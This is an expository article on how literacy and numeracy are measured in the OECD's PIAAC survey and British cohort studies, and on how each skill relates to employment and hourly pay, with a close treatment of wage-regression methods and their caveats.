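# Literacy, numeracy and employability, and which skills AI automation leaves protected

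## What literacy, numeracy and employability mean and how they are measured

Literacy is the ability to understand, evaluate and use written text. Numeracy is the ability to use and reason with numbers, quantities, charts and simple mathematics in everyday and working life. Both affect pay and employability, which is a person's chance of getting and keeping paid work. Economists have long compared the two to learn whether weak literacy or weak numeracy does more harm at work. The answer does not necessarily show which skills will lose value as AI systems learn to read, write, calculate and draw. What employers pay for a skill today depends on how many people have it and how much work requires it, and separate evidence is needed to judge what they will pay once a machine can do some of that work.

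Most of the evidence on the current value of literacy and numeracy comes from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Cycle 1 covered 39 countries between 2011 and 2018, and Cycle 2 covered 31 countries and economies in 2022–2023. The OECD's *The assessment frameworks for Cycle 2 of PIAAC* describes the procedure. Each country draws a random sample of residents aged 16 to 65, large enough to yield at least 5,000 completed cases per language. An interviewer visits each person at home, spends about half an hour asking about education and work, and then hands over a tablet for a test that takes an hour on average and has no time limit. The software chooses harder or easier sets of questions depending on how the person is doing. Testing skills directly improved on earlier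 research, which mostly had to use years of schooling as a stand-in for skill.

### What the tests contain

The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines literacy as finding, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts to pursue one's own goals, learn or take part in society. Of the 80 literacy questions in the pool, 30 require people to find something in a text, 35 to understand the text, and 15 to judge whether it is accurate, credible or relevant. Texts include menus, forms, tables and web pages as well as paragraphs.

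The same framework defines numeracy as "accessing, using and reasoning critically with mathematical content, information and ideas" to manage the mathematical demands of adult life. This is much broader than arithmetic. Only 19 of the 80 numeracy questions concern quantity and number, while 28 concern data and chance and the rest deal with shapes, measurement, ratios and rates of change. Someone who can multiply quickly but cannot read a graph will not score well. The test designers kept the wording short and simple to limit how much reading ability affects scores.

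One published literacy item, "Bread", uses a short passage about bread and crackers. Test-takers have to tap the sentence that gives the moisture level at which crackers go soft. The question is easy because crackers appear only in the last paragraph, and only one sentence there mentions soft ones. In a harder question on the same passage, test-takers have to infer whether each of several statements is true of bread, crackers or both.

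In "Wallpaper", a published numeracy item, someone has used an on-screen calculator to work out how many rolls a room needs, but has entered at least one wrong value. The test-taker has to find the mistake and type in the right figure. The calculator does the arithmetic, so the item tests whether the test-taker can recognise wrong inputs.

Neither test requires people to write. They answer by tapping, dragging or entering a number, and the OECD framework rules out "constructed responses", meaning answers that test-takers compose themselves. A person who reads well but cannot draft a clear letter can therefore get a high literacy score. Good readers may usually be good writers too, but PIAAC data cannot show whether this is so. This gap is minor for most questions about schooling and pay but serious for questions about AI, because AI systems write as well as read, and a pay premium for reading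 does not show what employers pay for writing.

The survey also tests people in a particular language, usually the official one. An immigrant who reads fluently in another language may score low, and that score measures command of the local language as much as general literacy.

### The 500-point scale

For each skill, PIAAC uses a single scale from 0 to 500 to measure both people's ability and the difficulty of questions. According to the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, a person has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals their score. For someone who scores 300 in literacy, the chance rises to 95% on a 250-point question and falls to 28% on a 350-point one. One 215-point question asks the reader to find in a brochure how many docking bases a city's bicycle rental scheme has. The brochure states the number but includes several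 others as distractions.

The OECD divides each scale into six levels. The table gives each level's score range, the average share of adults at that level across participating OECD countries in 2023, and a rough description of what they can do.

| Level | Score | Literacy: share of adults | Numeracy: share of adults | Typical reading | Typical work with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | 8.9% | 8.6% | Makes sense of single sentences | Adds and subtracts small numbers |
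| 1 | 176–225 | 17.1% | 16.3% | Finds clearly signposted facts on one page | Does simple sums with whole numbers or money |
| 2 | 226–275 | 31.4% | 30.6% | Draws simple inferences, uses basic websites | Handles several steps, reads stacked bar charts |
| 3 | 276–325 | 30.9% | 30.6% | Compares long texts that may conflict | Combines several sources of data |
| 4 | 326–375 | 10.6% | 12.2% | Works through dense, abstract material | Plans a solution to an unfamiliar problem |
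| 5 | 376 and over | 1.1% | 1.7% | Not directly tested | Judges whether data support a claim |

Adults are usually counted as low-skilled if they score at Level 1 or below. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that, on average, 26% of adults had low literacy by this standard and 25% had low numeracy. Many adults are low in both, since the two scores are correlated. The figures vary widely by country. In Japan 10% of adults were low in each skill, while in Chile 53% were low in literacy and 56% in numeracy. Most low-skilled adults can read and count to some extent. The OECD's *Adult numeracy skills* describes adults at Level 1 as able to handle money and pick a single figure out of a table, but liable to struggle with tasks that have several steps.

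Literacy and numeracy are scored on separate scales, and a point on one is not equivalent to a point on the other. The OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies* therefore warns against concluding from the average scores in the table, 260 in literacy and 263 in numeracy, that adults are about equally good at both skills or slightly better with numbers. The two skills can be soundly compared only by rank, so a person is relatively better at reading if they rank higher among adults in literacy than in numeracy.

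The numeracy test also has harder questions than the literacy test. The OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists two numeracy items at Level 5, with difficulties of 422 and 496 points, but the hardest literacy item has a difficulty of 372, just short of that level. PIAAC therefore reveals little about what separates a very good reader from an exceptional one.

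### Having a job, and what it pays

"Employability" is loosely defined, so studies that use the word may measure different things. PIAAC uses the categories of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Employed people have paid work. Unemployed people have none and are looking for it. Everyone else is out of the labour force, including retirees, students and people whose health or family circumstances keep them from seeking a job.

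Some studies compare the employed only with the unemployed, meaning people who are looking for work. Others compare them with everyone who has no job, for whatever reason. The choice can change the result a great deal. If 72 of 100 adults have jobs, 4 are looking and 24 are doing neither, then 95% of the labour force (72 of 76) and 72% of all adults are employed. If eight workers then lose their jobs for lack of some skill and do not look for new ones, employment falls only to 94% of the labour force (64 of 68) but to 64% of all adults.

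A study that leaves out people who are not looking for work leaves out the group with the lowest average scores. In the OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills*, which covers adults aged 25 to 65 who are not in formal education, average numeracy was 270 points for the employed, 247 for the unemployed and 234 for people out of the labour force. The literacy averages were 265, 246 and 232. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz exclude people out of the labour force from their employment analysis in an OECD chapter on the returns to skills and training, so their result concerns success in finding work among people who want it. But including that group makes the comparison harder to interpret, because illness and early retirement keep people out of work for reasons that may have nothing to do with how well they read or count, and older adults tend to score lower anyway. A gap in scores also does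 not show whether better skills led to employment, since having a job gives people practice.

Hourly pay is a separate outcome from having a job, and a skill may matter a lot for one and little for the other. Monthly earnings mix in the difference between full-time and part-time work, which dividing pay by hours removes. But only people with jobs have an hourly wage. If weak reading keeps some people out of work, the pay comparison excludes them and understates the effect of weak reading.

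### Standard deviations and the wage regression

A point of literacy and a point of numeracy are not equivalent, so economists convert both into standard deviations, a measure of spread. IZA World of Labor's *What is the economic value of literacy and numeracy?* explains that moving up one standard deviation takes a person from the 50th percentile to the 84th. In 2023 a standard deviation was 55 points in literacy and 58 in numeracy, slightly more than one full level. A course that added ten points to a person's numeracy score would raise it by about a sixth of a standard deviation.

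International studies often calculate a single standard deviation across all countries, although scores are more spread out in some countries than in others. In literacy, the gap between the top and bottom tenths of adults is more than 160 points in the United States and less than 115 in Lithuania. The same difference in points therefore spans more percentile ranks in Lithuania.

To estimate how pay varies with skill, economists fit an equation to data on many workers. The basic version is:

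ln(wage) = a + b × score + c₁ × experience + c₂ × experience² + d × female + error

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of hourly pay. The score is in standard deviations from the average, experience is in years, and "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The equation also includes experience squared because pay tends to climb quickly early in a career and then flatten. The error term covers everything else that affects pay.

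Economists call b the return to the skill. Because the equation uses the logarithm of hourly pay, b is approximately a proportional difference in pay. If b is 0.10, a worker who scores one standard deviation higher than another of the same sex and experience can be expected to earn about 10% more per hour. The exact figure is 10.5%, because e^0.10 is 1.105, so $20 an hour becomes about $22.10. For employment, Lassébie and colleagues use a similar equation in which the outcome is 1 for a person with a job and 0 for a person without one. Here, a coefficient of 0.01 means a one percentage point higher probability of having a job.

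The coefficient called a "return" is only an association between skills and wages. People who read and calculate well may also be more motivated or better at dealing with others, and employers may be paying for those traits. IZA World of Labor points out that, if so, teaching people to read or calculate better would not necessarily raise their wages.

Many studies control for years of education, and the estimated return to skill then nearly always shrinks. This is partly because children who read and calculate well tend to stay in education longer, and education improves their reading and calculation. With this control, the studies compare people who have equal years of education but different scores. If good numeracy got someone into university, any advantage they gained from going there is counted as a return to education.

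Leaving schooling out of the equation raises the estimated return to a skill by the return to schooling multiplied by the extra schooling that goes with a higher score. Suppose, with invented figures, that numeracy has a return of 0.10 with schooling controlled for, that a standard deviation of schooling has a return of 0.15, and that people who score one standard deviation higher in numeracy have half a standard deviation more schooling. Without schooling in the equation, the return to numeracy would be 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.175.

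If a study doesn't control for education, its estimate of the return to numeracy includes the effects of other things that education provides, such as a certificate that impresses employers or the habit of perseverance. Controlling for education reduces this problem, but it also leaves out the benefit numeracy brings by making more schooling possible. Two studies of the same workers can therefore report quite different returns because only one controls for education, and a fair comparison of literacy with numeracy has to use the same controls for both.

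Language models are the AI systems most relevant to these skills. They read and produce text, and current ones also write code, do mathematics and interpret images. Image models produce pictures from a description, which is a different ability from interpreting them.

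## The effect of lacking basic reading or basic arithmetic

In a standard wage regression, each extra standard deviation of skill is associated with the same percentage increase in pay at every skill level. This could hide the harm to people who cannot follow a written instruction or check a payslip. Some researchers have therefore set a minimum standard for each skill and studied the jobs and pay of people who fall below it. It is hard to separate the effects of literacy and numeracy this way because few people fall below the standard in only one skill.

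### The British cohort studies

Much of the evidence comes from two British surveys that follow the same people through life. The National Child Development Study covers people born in one week of 1958, and the 1970 British Cohort Study covers people born in one week of 1970.

Bynner and Parsons (1997), in *Does Numeracy Matter?*, used a tenth of the 1958 cohort, 1,714 people whom interviewers tested at age 37. The test had eight everyday reading tasks and nine everyday number tasks, each with two or three sub-questions. Bynner and Parsons sorted people into four groups: poor at both skills, poor at numeracy only, poor at literacy only, and competent at both. Seventy per cent were competent at both, which leaves about 514 people in the other three groups, or an average of 86 per group when each is split by sex. In a group that size, an employment rate of 70% has a margin of error of about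 ten percentage points either way, so small differences between the groups may be due to chance.

Bynner and Parsons were surprised to find that, among both men and women, rates of full-time work were lowest in the groups with poor numeracy rather than those with poor literacy. People who were poor at both skills were the most likely to do manual work, followed closely by those who read competently but had poor numeracy. People with poor literacy but competent numeracy were less likely to do manual work. Those with poor numeracy had often left school early and without qualifications, and their jobs tended to offer low pay and little training. Women with poor numeracy seemed especially likely to miss out on the clerical and sales jobs they wanted.

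Among women in the 1958 cohort who did not work full-time, those with poor numeracy tended to have part-time jobs, while those with poor literacy tended to be at home looking after their families. For these women, poor literacy may therefore have been a greater handicap than poor numeracy in getting paid work of any kind.

Early school-leaving could also account for some of the difference. In a companion article, *Numeracy and employment*, Parsons and Bynner (1997) compared people with poor and good numeracy only among those who read well, and for much of the analysis only among those who had left full-time education at 16. They later studied the 1970 cohort. Between the ages of 16 and 34, men with poor numeracy had spent an average of 13 months unemployed, against four months for men with good numeracy. For women, the averages were six months and two. The ratios were much the same when the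 comparison was limited to people who had left full-time education at 16, so unequal schooling cannot be the whole explanation.

Parsons and Bynner (2005), in *Does numeracy matter more?*, revisited the comparison with data from both cohorts and found a difference between the sexes. Poor numeracy disadvantaged women even when they could read competently. Women with poor numeracy were less likely to work full-time at 30, however many children they had, and those with jobs were more likely to do unskilled or semi-skilled work. In the 1970 cohort they were also less likely to have any paid work, even part-time, so the disadvantage affected their employability as well as their hours and type of work. The evidence for men was less clear, since those with poor numeracy alone did not fare worse than those who were poor at both skills.

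Parsons and Bynner suggest that the jobs women were entering explain the difference. Office work increasingly involved managing accounts and using computers, and a woman who was uneasy with numbers had fewer openings there than a man with the same weakness had in manual trades. This explanation fits the earlier finding about clerical and sales work, although neither report tests it directly.

Parsons and Bynner also found that unemployment at 30 was more than twice as common among people with poor numeracy as among those with competent numeracy, and that hourly pay was lowest for men with poor numeracy. But these comparisons group people by numeracy alone, so the group with poor numeracy includes people who also read badly, and some of the group's disadvantage may come from their poor reading.

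The same caution applies to the employment rates that Bynner and Parsons calculated for the 1970 cohort, which interviewers tested at age 34. They used Britain's national standards for adult skills, which rise from Entry 1 through Entry 2, Entry 3 and Level 1 to Level 2. Level 2 corresponds to a good pass in the exams that pupils take at 16, and Level 1 to a weaker pass. The British Level 1 is therefore a respectable minimum, whereas Level 1 in PIAAC indicates low skill.

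| Numeracy at 34 | Men in full-time work | Women in full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 or below | 85% | 34% |
| Entry 3 | 88% | 39% |
| Level 1 | 92% | 51% |
| Level 2 or above | 95% | 48% |

The gap between the bottom group and those at Level 1 is 7 percentage points for men and 17 for women. Some of the women's gap probably reflects family size, because 18% of women with poor numeracy had at least three children by then, compared with 11% of women with good numeracy. The pattern also depends on the method. *The value of basic skills in the British labour market* (Vignoles, de Coulon and Marcenaro-Gutierrez, 2008) links women's employment in this cohort to literacy and men's to numeracy.

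### Whether joblessness weakens numeracy

Both cohorts took these tests well into their working lives, so a low score could be a result of unemployment as well as a cause. Parsons and Bynner examined this in *Lack of employment*, using a maths test that members of the 1958 cohort had taken at 16. Among people who left school at that age, those who had spent longer out of paid work had lower numeracy at 37, even after allowing for how well they did in maths at 16. The association was strongest for men who had been poor at maths at 16. People seem to need a certain command of maths to retain it through a long period without work, though training gave some protection.

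Bynner and Parsons found that numeracy fades sooner and further than literacy when people lose their jobs. If two men leave school equally weak in both skills and one then spends several years unemployed, he may score much lower than the other in numeracy at 37 but only slightly lower in literacy. A researcher who has only the adult scores would conclude that numeracy matters more for keeping a job, although the difference in numeracy came after the unemployment. The cohort reports therefore probably overstate the harm from poor numeracy, though it is unclear by how much.

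### Two British samples with different answers

In *Measuring and assessing the impact of basic skills on labour market outcomes*, a 2000 working paper published in a journal in 2001, Steven McIntosh and Anna Vignoles used regressions to estimate how much more people earned, and how much more likely they were to have a job, if they had reached Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. Their estimates compare people who had reached Level 1 with people who had not, so they are not comparable with returns per standard deviation of skill.

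The first sample was 1,570 members of the 1958 cohort. After controls, people who had reached Level 1 in numeracy earned 6–7% more than those who had not, and were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to be in work. People who had reached Level 1 in literacy earned only 1–3% more than those who had not, and were no more likely to be in work. These results agree with Bynner and Parsons, as expected, because the scores come from the same tests of the same people.

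The second sample was 1,533 people from the British part of the International Adult Literacy Survey, a forerunner of PIAAC. People in it who had reached Level 1 in literacy earned 11% more than those who hadn't, compared with 1% to 3% more in the first sample. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to be in work. Both samples come from Britain in the mid-1990s, so a change in the economy can't explain the difference between the two earnings estimates.

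The cohort's reading test had only eight tasks, and 20% of people got full marks, so it could not separate good readers from very good ones. That need not distort a comparison around a minimum standard, which depends on the weaker readers. But with so few tasks, a few slips could put a competent reader in the weak group, and such errors make the pay gap look smaller than it is. The international survey used a longer test and also asked people to read documents such as forms, tables and charts. Being comfortable with numbers helps with those, so its literacy scores may partly reflect numeracy.

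The two samples also allowed different controls. The cohort study had followed its members since birth, so it included their childhood test scores and details of their families. The international survey collected data from each person only once and had much less information about their early life. If bright children from well-off homes tend both to read well and to earn well, an estimate of literacy's effect that doesn't control for ability and background will include some of that advantage. This probably inflates both the 11% figure and the 10-point employment gap.

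The international survey also measured pay less precisely, because it recorded earnings in bands. Two people at opposite ends of a band count as earning the same, while a small difference in pay can look large if it crosses a boundary. Banding makes the estimate less certain but does not clearly bias it up or down. Everyone in the cohort was 37, while the international survey sampled adults from 16 to 65, and people are out of work for different reasons at 37 than at 20 or 60.

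These differences suggest that the cohort figure for literacy is too low and the international figure too high. The numeracy finding is firmer because it held under the more demanding controls, although those controls do not remove the effect of unemployment on adult scores. McIntosh and Vignoles therefore give good reason to think that weak numeracy goes with lower pay, but much weaker reason to think that weak literacy does not.

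A larger 2003 survey, Skills for Life, tested about 8,000 adults in England against the national standards. Grinyer (2005) used these data in *Literacy, Numeracy and the labour market* to estimate that workers with Level 1 numeracy earned at least 6% more per hour than those below it, which is close to the cohort result. Earnings were also more closely related to numeracy than to literacy.

About 47% of adults in the survey fell below Level 1 in numeracy but only about 16% in literacy, so Level 1 is also a harder standard in numeracy. That alone would not produce a larger pay gap for numeracy, because the average difference in skill between adults above and below the line is similar for the two skills. If scores follow a bell curve, the difference is about 1.6 standard deviations for numeracy and slightly more, about 1.8, for literacy. This difference is calculated as φ(z) / (p × (1 − p)),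 where p is the share of adults below the line, z is the line's position in standard deviations from the average, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there.

A more serious problem is that few people are weak only in literacy. In Skills for Life, 91% of adults below Level 1 in literacy were also below it in numeracy. The remaining 9% make up less than 1.5% of all adults, or a little over 100 people in the survey, and some had no job and therefore no wage. So researchers know little about how the British labour market treats people who calculate well but read badly, though they know more about the many who read adequately but struggle with numbers.

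### Adults with low skills in 2023

The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) has far more data but mostly does not separate the two skills. It counts adults as low-skilled if they score at Level 1 or below on PIAAC in *either* literacy or numeracy, and compares them with adults at Level 2 or 3 in both. On average across participating OECD countries, 31% of adults were low-skilled, with 26% low in literacy and 25% low in numeracy. These figures imply that about 20% were low in both, 6% in literacy only and 5% in numeracy only. The main results therefore chiefly describe adults who were low in both skills, who made up nearly two-thirds of the low-skilled group.

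About 30% of adults with weak basic skills were out of the labour force, compared with 19% of those with medium skills. After the OECD adjusted for age, gender and migration background, the difference remained statistically significant in 27 of 31 countries and economies, and exceeded 15 percentage points in England, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

The gap in unemployment was smaller, at 8% against 5%, and was significant in only 12 countries. This may be partly because employers in many countries were short of workers at the time of the survey and were hiring people they might otherwise have turned down. A study limited to people who had jobs or were looking for one would have missed most of the disadvantage. The OECD does not attribute all of this disadvantage to low skills, since time out of work also weakens skills.

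Low-skilled workers earned an average of $20.50 an hour and medium-skilled workers $25.50, about 24% more, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Medium-skilled workers earned 8% more in Poland and over 50% more in Chile and Singapore. In South Korea and the United States, the gap was no longer significant after the OECD adjusted for age, gender and migration background. The OECD did not adjust for education, so the remaining gaps include the extra pay that qualifications bring.

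Only one part of the chapter reports pay for each skill separately, showing how average hourly pay rises from one PIAAC level to the next. In literacy, the steepest rise comes between Levels 2 and 3, above the low-skill cutoff. In numeracy, pay rises more steeply overall and notably at the highest levels. Neither pattern suggests that the pay advantage comes only from getting out of the bottom levels. But people who score high in one skill usually score high in the other, so the figures for each skill include some of the reward for the other.

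### Poorer countries

Illiteracy is much more common outside the mostly rich countries that take part in PIAAC. *Education and Employability*, a review by Thelma Obiakor and Kirsty Newman for the RISE research programme on schooling in developing countries, cites a study of ten low- and middle-income countries. About half of the young adults in that study who had gone no further than primary school were functionally illiterate. Basic numeracy is often weak too. In a test of pupils in their second and third years of school in 13 countries, the share who could complete a set of simple number tasks ranged from 5% to 57%.

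Higher literacy also goes with higher pay among full-time wage workers in a range of low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to work by Chua (2017) that the review draws on. Weak basic skills also seem to reduce what people gain from further schooling. For example, a teenager who cannot read a textbook will learn little from a vocational course that relies on one. In Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania, an extra year of education went with a smaller rise in earnings for people with poor basic skills than for people with better ones.

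Many people in poor countries farm or run small businesses rather than work full-time for wages. In Ghana, business owners who scored higher on basic cognitive tests were more likely to adopt good management practices, and those with more education kept better written records. Farmers with primary schooling tend to make higher profits than farmers with none. Most of this evidence concerns schooling, which is a poor guide to skill in places where many people finish primary school unable to read.

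There is much less evidence on whether literacy helps people in poor countries find work. The RISE Programme review argues that unemployment there generally results from a shortage of jobs rather than skills. If so, teaching one person to read may help them win a job that someone else would have got, but teaching everyone to read would not raise employment nearly as much. Long-term studies like the British ones are rare, and researchers cannot ethically choose at random who learns to read, so it is uncertain how much of the link between literacy and earnings is causal. Chua's figures cover only literacy, so they don't show whether basic arithmetic would be worth more or less to the same workers.

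## The effect of further skill on employment and pay

A minimum standard does not capture differences in skill among the people who meet it, or among those who don't. Estimates that use the full range of scores can show whether a competent reader gains by becoming a good one, or whether a clerk who can work out a percentage would earn more if she could also interpret a complicated graph. In most of these estimates, numeracy has a larger effect on pay than literacy, though the difference is usually small. There is little evidence on how literacy affects employment, and estimates of numeracy's effect on employment vary more than tenfold.

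### Employment at 34 in Britain

Vignoles and colleagues used the 1970 British Cohort Study, whose members took literacy and numeracy tests at age 34. They counted people as employed if they had spent more months of the previous year in work than in any other state, such as unemployment, long-term sickness or looking after a home. The comparison therefore included people who were not looking for a job. They put both scores in the same equation, so the estimate for each skill is based on comparing people with equal scores in the other.

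Among women, an extra standard deviation of literacy was associated with a 3.5-percentage-point higher chance of being mostly in work. The estimate for numeracy was 1.8 points and not statistically significant. Among men, the estimates were 2.3 points for numeracy and a statistically insignificant 0.7 for literacy. These estimates control for test scores at ages 5 and 10, family background and highest qualification. For full-time work, the estimates for women were 4.7 points for literacy and 2.7 for numeracy, while those for men were 3.4 points for numeracy and close to zero for literacy.

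Numeracy may still matter for women's employment. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be from about zero to four points for numeracy and from 1.5 to 5.5 for literacy. These ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain which skill matters more. The estimates for men are more precise, but so many men had jobs at 34 that neither skill could make much difference.

Parsons and Bynner, who studied the same cohort, stressed the harm that poor numeracy does to women. Part of the disagreement comes from the controls that Vignoles and colleagues used. Without controls, their estimates for women were similar, at 4.0 points for literacy and 3.5 for numeracy. Controlling for test scores at age 10 reduced the numeracy estimate to 2.0 but the literacy estimate only to 3.7. Some of the disadvantage that simpler comparisons attribute to poor numeracy therefore reflects differences already present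 in childhood. But one of the tests at 10 was in maths, and scores on it correlate at about 0.6 with numeracy at 34. If a woman has been good with numbers since primary school and got her job because of it, the adjusted estimate leaves out much of that benefit.

Cut-offs can produce a disagreement too. In this cohort, 14% of people had numeracy at Entry 2 or below, and 8% had literacy below Level 1. Suppose the employment rate is 7 percentage points lower for women in the bottom 14% for numeracy than for other women, and numeracy makes no difference above that cut-off. Suppose also that employment rises steadily by 3.5 points with each standard deviation of literacy. If scores follow a bell curve, the 8% of women with weak literacy will also be about 7 points behind the rest, so comparing weak and competent women would make the two skills look equally important. But a straight line fitted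 to all the women's scores would rise by 3.5 points per standard deviation of literacy and only 1.6 per standard deviation of numeracy, because extra numeracy changes nothing for most women.

Those figures are invented, but Bynner and Parsons calculated rates of full-time work for women in this cohort that follow a similar pattern, rising with numeracy up to Level 1 and then levelling off. Poor numeracy may therefore be a serious handicap for women, even though the average gain from extra numeracy is small.

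### Pay in the same cohort

Vignoles and colleagues also found that literacy had a higher return in hourly pay than numeracy. With no controls, an extra standard deviation of literacy was associated with 20% higher pay, and one of numeracy with 17%. Controlling for test scores at age 10 reduced these figures to 16% and 13%. In their preferred estimates, which also control for family background, they were 14% and 11%. Adding education, disability, children and past spells out of work reduced them to about 11% and 9%, though some of these factors may result from poor skills. Men and women had similar returns.

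The equation included the square of each score because pay rose faster at higher levels of skill. The 14% and 11% apply to someone who moves from the average to one standard deviation above it. For someone who moves from one standard deviation below the average up to it, the same coefficients imply about 9% for literacy and 6% for numeracy. The tests measured high levels of skill poorly because they were designed mainly for people with weak skills. The average literacy score was between 22 and 23 out of 27.

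Literacy's lead over numeracy is also uncertain. The gap of three percentage points is small relative to the margin of error, and it disappears in a simpler equation without squared scores, where the coefficients are 0.095 for literacy and 0.102 for numeracy. The gap is also absent in the older cohort, people born in 1958 and tested in 1995, for whom Vignoles and colleagues estimated a return of about 15% to each skill. The return to numeracy was lower in the younger cohort, but the older sample had only 854 people and the change was not statistically significant.

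### Pay in 23 countries

Cycle 1 of PIAAC allowed much larger comparisons. *Returns to skills around the world* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2014) used it to study 35,854 full-time employees aged 35 to 54 in 23 countries. It focused on this age range because mid-career pay is a better guide to lifetime earnings. The return to numeracy was 14% among workers aged 25 to 34 and about four percentage points higher among older ones, perhaps because employers take time to find out what their staff can do. Studies of young workers therefore probably understate what a skill is worth over a career.

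Hanushek and colleagues found that, controlling for sex and work experience but not schooling, workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 17.8% more per hour. When they replaced numeracy with literacy, the figure was 17.1%. When they included both scores, it was 12.0% for numeracy and 6.8% for literacy.

The two sets of figures are consistent. The scores have a correlation of 0.87, so a worker who is one standard deviation higher in numeracy is on average 0.87 of a standard deviation higher in literacy. The estimate for numeracy alone therefore includes the return to numeracy plus most of the return to literacy, or 12.0 + 0.87 × 6.8 = 17.9. For literacy alone, the sum is 6.8 + 0.87 × 12.0 = 17.2. The separate estimates include the benefit of the other skill that people with a higher score usually have, while the joint estimates measure what one skill adds when the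 other stays the same.

In the joint estimates, the return to numeracy was statistically significant in every country and larger than the return to literacy in all but Austria, the Netherlands and Poland. Literacy had no significant return of its own in Estonia, France, Ireland, Norway and Slovakia, and its coefficient was negative in Japan. But numeracy's lead depends on which other skills are included. PIAAC also tested problem solving with computers in 19 of the countries. With that score included, the returns were 7.9% for numeracy, 7.6% for literacy and 3.7% for problem solving. Because one extra variable can change the order of two such closely correlated skills, the estimates of 12.0% for numeracy and 6.8% for literacy are weak evidence that numeracy is worth nearly twice as much.

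They also conflict with the British cohort, where literacy had the larger return when both skills were in the equation. The likelier reasons are differences in the content and length of the tests and in the ages of the workers. Controls cannot explain the conflict, because literacy already had the larger return in the cohort before Vignoles and colleagues added any. The country cannot explain it either, since the United Kingdom's PIAAC data show a larger return to numeracy.

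Controlling for sex is important because, among the full-time workers, women scored a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men in numeracy but almost the same in literacy. Without that control, anything else that raised men's pay would make numeracy look more valuable than it is. The return to numeracy was nearly identical for women and men.

The return to numeracy ranged from 12% in Sweden to 28% in the United States. It tended to be lower where more workers belonged to unions, where employment protection was stricter and where the public sector was larger. In Denmark, Finland and Norway, where wages are close together, extra numeracy moved workers up the national pay ranking by more than the international average, but each step up was worth less money. A low return therefore does not necessarily mean that employers care less about skill.

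Much of the return to numeracy comes through education, since it fell from 17.8% to 10.2% when workers with equal years of schooling were compared. In *Numeracy, literacy and earnings*, Dougherty (2000) used a long-running American survey that follows young people into working life. He found that both skills raised earnings mostly by helping people get further in education. Among people with the same education, numeracy also had a small direct effect that grew by about 6% a year, while literacy had no detectable direct effect.

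An economist who controls for education in Dougherty's data would conclude that numeracy, but not literacy, raises pay. That conclusion leaves out what good readers gain by getting into college, so it is more useful to an employer choosing between two graduates than to a parent deciding what a child should learn.

### Whether the returns are causal

None of these studies assigned skills to people at random, so part of each return may come from something other than skill. When Hanushek and colleagues controlled for parents' education, the return to numeracy fell from 17.8% to 16.2%. When they controlled for the worker's health instead, it fell to 17.3%. Both reductions are small, but parents' education captures only part of what a family provides.

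Errors in the tests have the opposite effect, because they weaken the measured association between skill and pay. To reduce this problem, Hanushek and colleagues predicted each person's numeracy from their literacy score and related pay to the predicted numeracy. The estimated return to numeracy rose from 17.8% to 20.1%.

Vignoles and colleagues instead predicted adult skills from ability tests at age 5 and, in some versions, how often someone had read to the child. Their estimates became about three to five times as large, with coefficients of 0.32 to 0.46 for literacy and 0.28 to 0.32 for numeracy. They took this as a sign that test error had made the ordinary estimates too low. That is plausible, but the larger estimates are not a safe guide to how much a literacy course would raise someone's wages. The method assumes that being read to as a child affects adult pay only by improving adult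 skills, and parents who read to their children often help them in other ways too.

### Pay in 2023

In the second cycle of PIAAC, the OECD found that one standard deviation of numeracy was associated with 9% higher hourly pay, and one of literacy with 8%, among adults aged 25 to 65 who were no longer in formal education. Both figures control for years of education, which explains much of why they are lower than the 17.8% and 17.1% that Hanushek and colleagues found. One standard deviation of education, about three years, was associated with 16% higher pay.

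Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz, in the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, use the same survey and estimate the return to numeracy at 11%. They report that literacy also has a positive and significant association with pay, but give no figure for it. Their numeracy estimate is two percentage points higher than the one in the earlier analysis of pay, though both analyses control for years of education. They also control for parents' education, which the earlier analysis did not. That would normally lower the estimate, so the higher figure must have another cause.

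One difference is that the 9% covers self-employed people as well as employees, while the 11% covers only employees. Hourly earnings are harder to measure for the self-employed, and the errors could obscure the association with skill. But in Cycle 1, Hanushek and colleagues found that including the self-employed made little difference.

The scoring may matter more. Each person in PIAAC answers only some of the questions, so the survey supplies ten plausible scores per person instead of one. Lassébie and colleagues averaged the ten, which reduces some of the error and can strengthen the association with pay. They also describe a standard deviation as 58 points, whereas the earlier OECD estimates use each country's own spread of scores. That probably explains little of the gap, since the same change raised the return in Cycle 1 only from 17.8% to 18.3%. The OECD has not reconciled the two figures,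 and the sample and the scoring are only the most likely causes. The two analyses of the same survey differ by two percentage points on the return to numeracy, which is twice the gap between numeracy and literacy in the earlier analysis.

When Lassébie and colleagues compared people in the same occupation and similar firms, the return to numeracy fell from 11% to 7%. Occupation accounted for most of the fall, so a good part of the benefit comes from getting into better-paid occupations, and the rest comes from higher pay within an occupation. The return was around 10% for managers, 8–9% for clerical workers and about 5% for people in elementary occupations such as cleaning. Extra years of education brought almost no return in elementary occupations, so numeracy seems to raise pay even in jobs where qualifications add little. The return to literacy varied less between occupations.

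The OECD's *Why skills use matters* reports that, among full-time workers with similar education in the same occupation and industry, scoring one standard deviation higher in numeracy was associated with 8.5% higher pay, and in literacy with 7% higher pay. Each skill had its own equation, so each figure includes some of the reward for the other skill. Numeracy is again ahead, but a different choice of sample or controls could erase the difference.

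The same chapter compares having a skill with using it at work. PIAAC asks workers how often they do things such as reading documents or making calculations. Among people with equal literacy scores, those who read one standard deviation more often at work earned 5% more. The equivalent figure for using numbers was 4.3%. Reading at work therefore had a slightly higher return than using numbers, although numeracy itself had a higher return than literacy. Both skills had higher returns than their use at work, perhaps because employers value what workers could do as well as what their present job requires.

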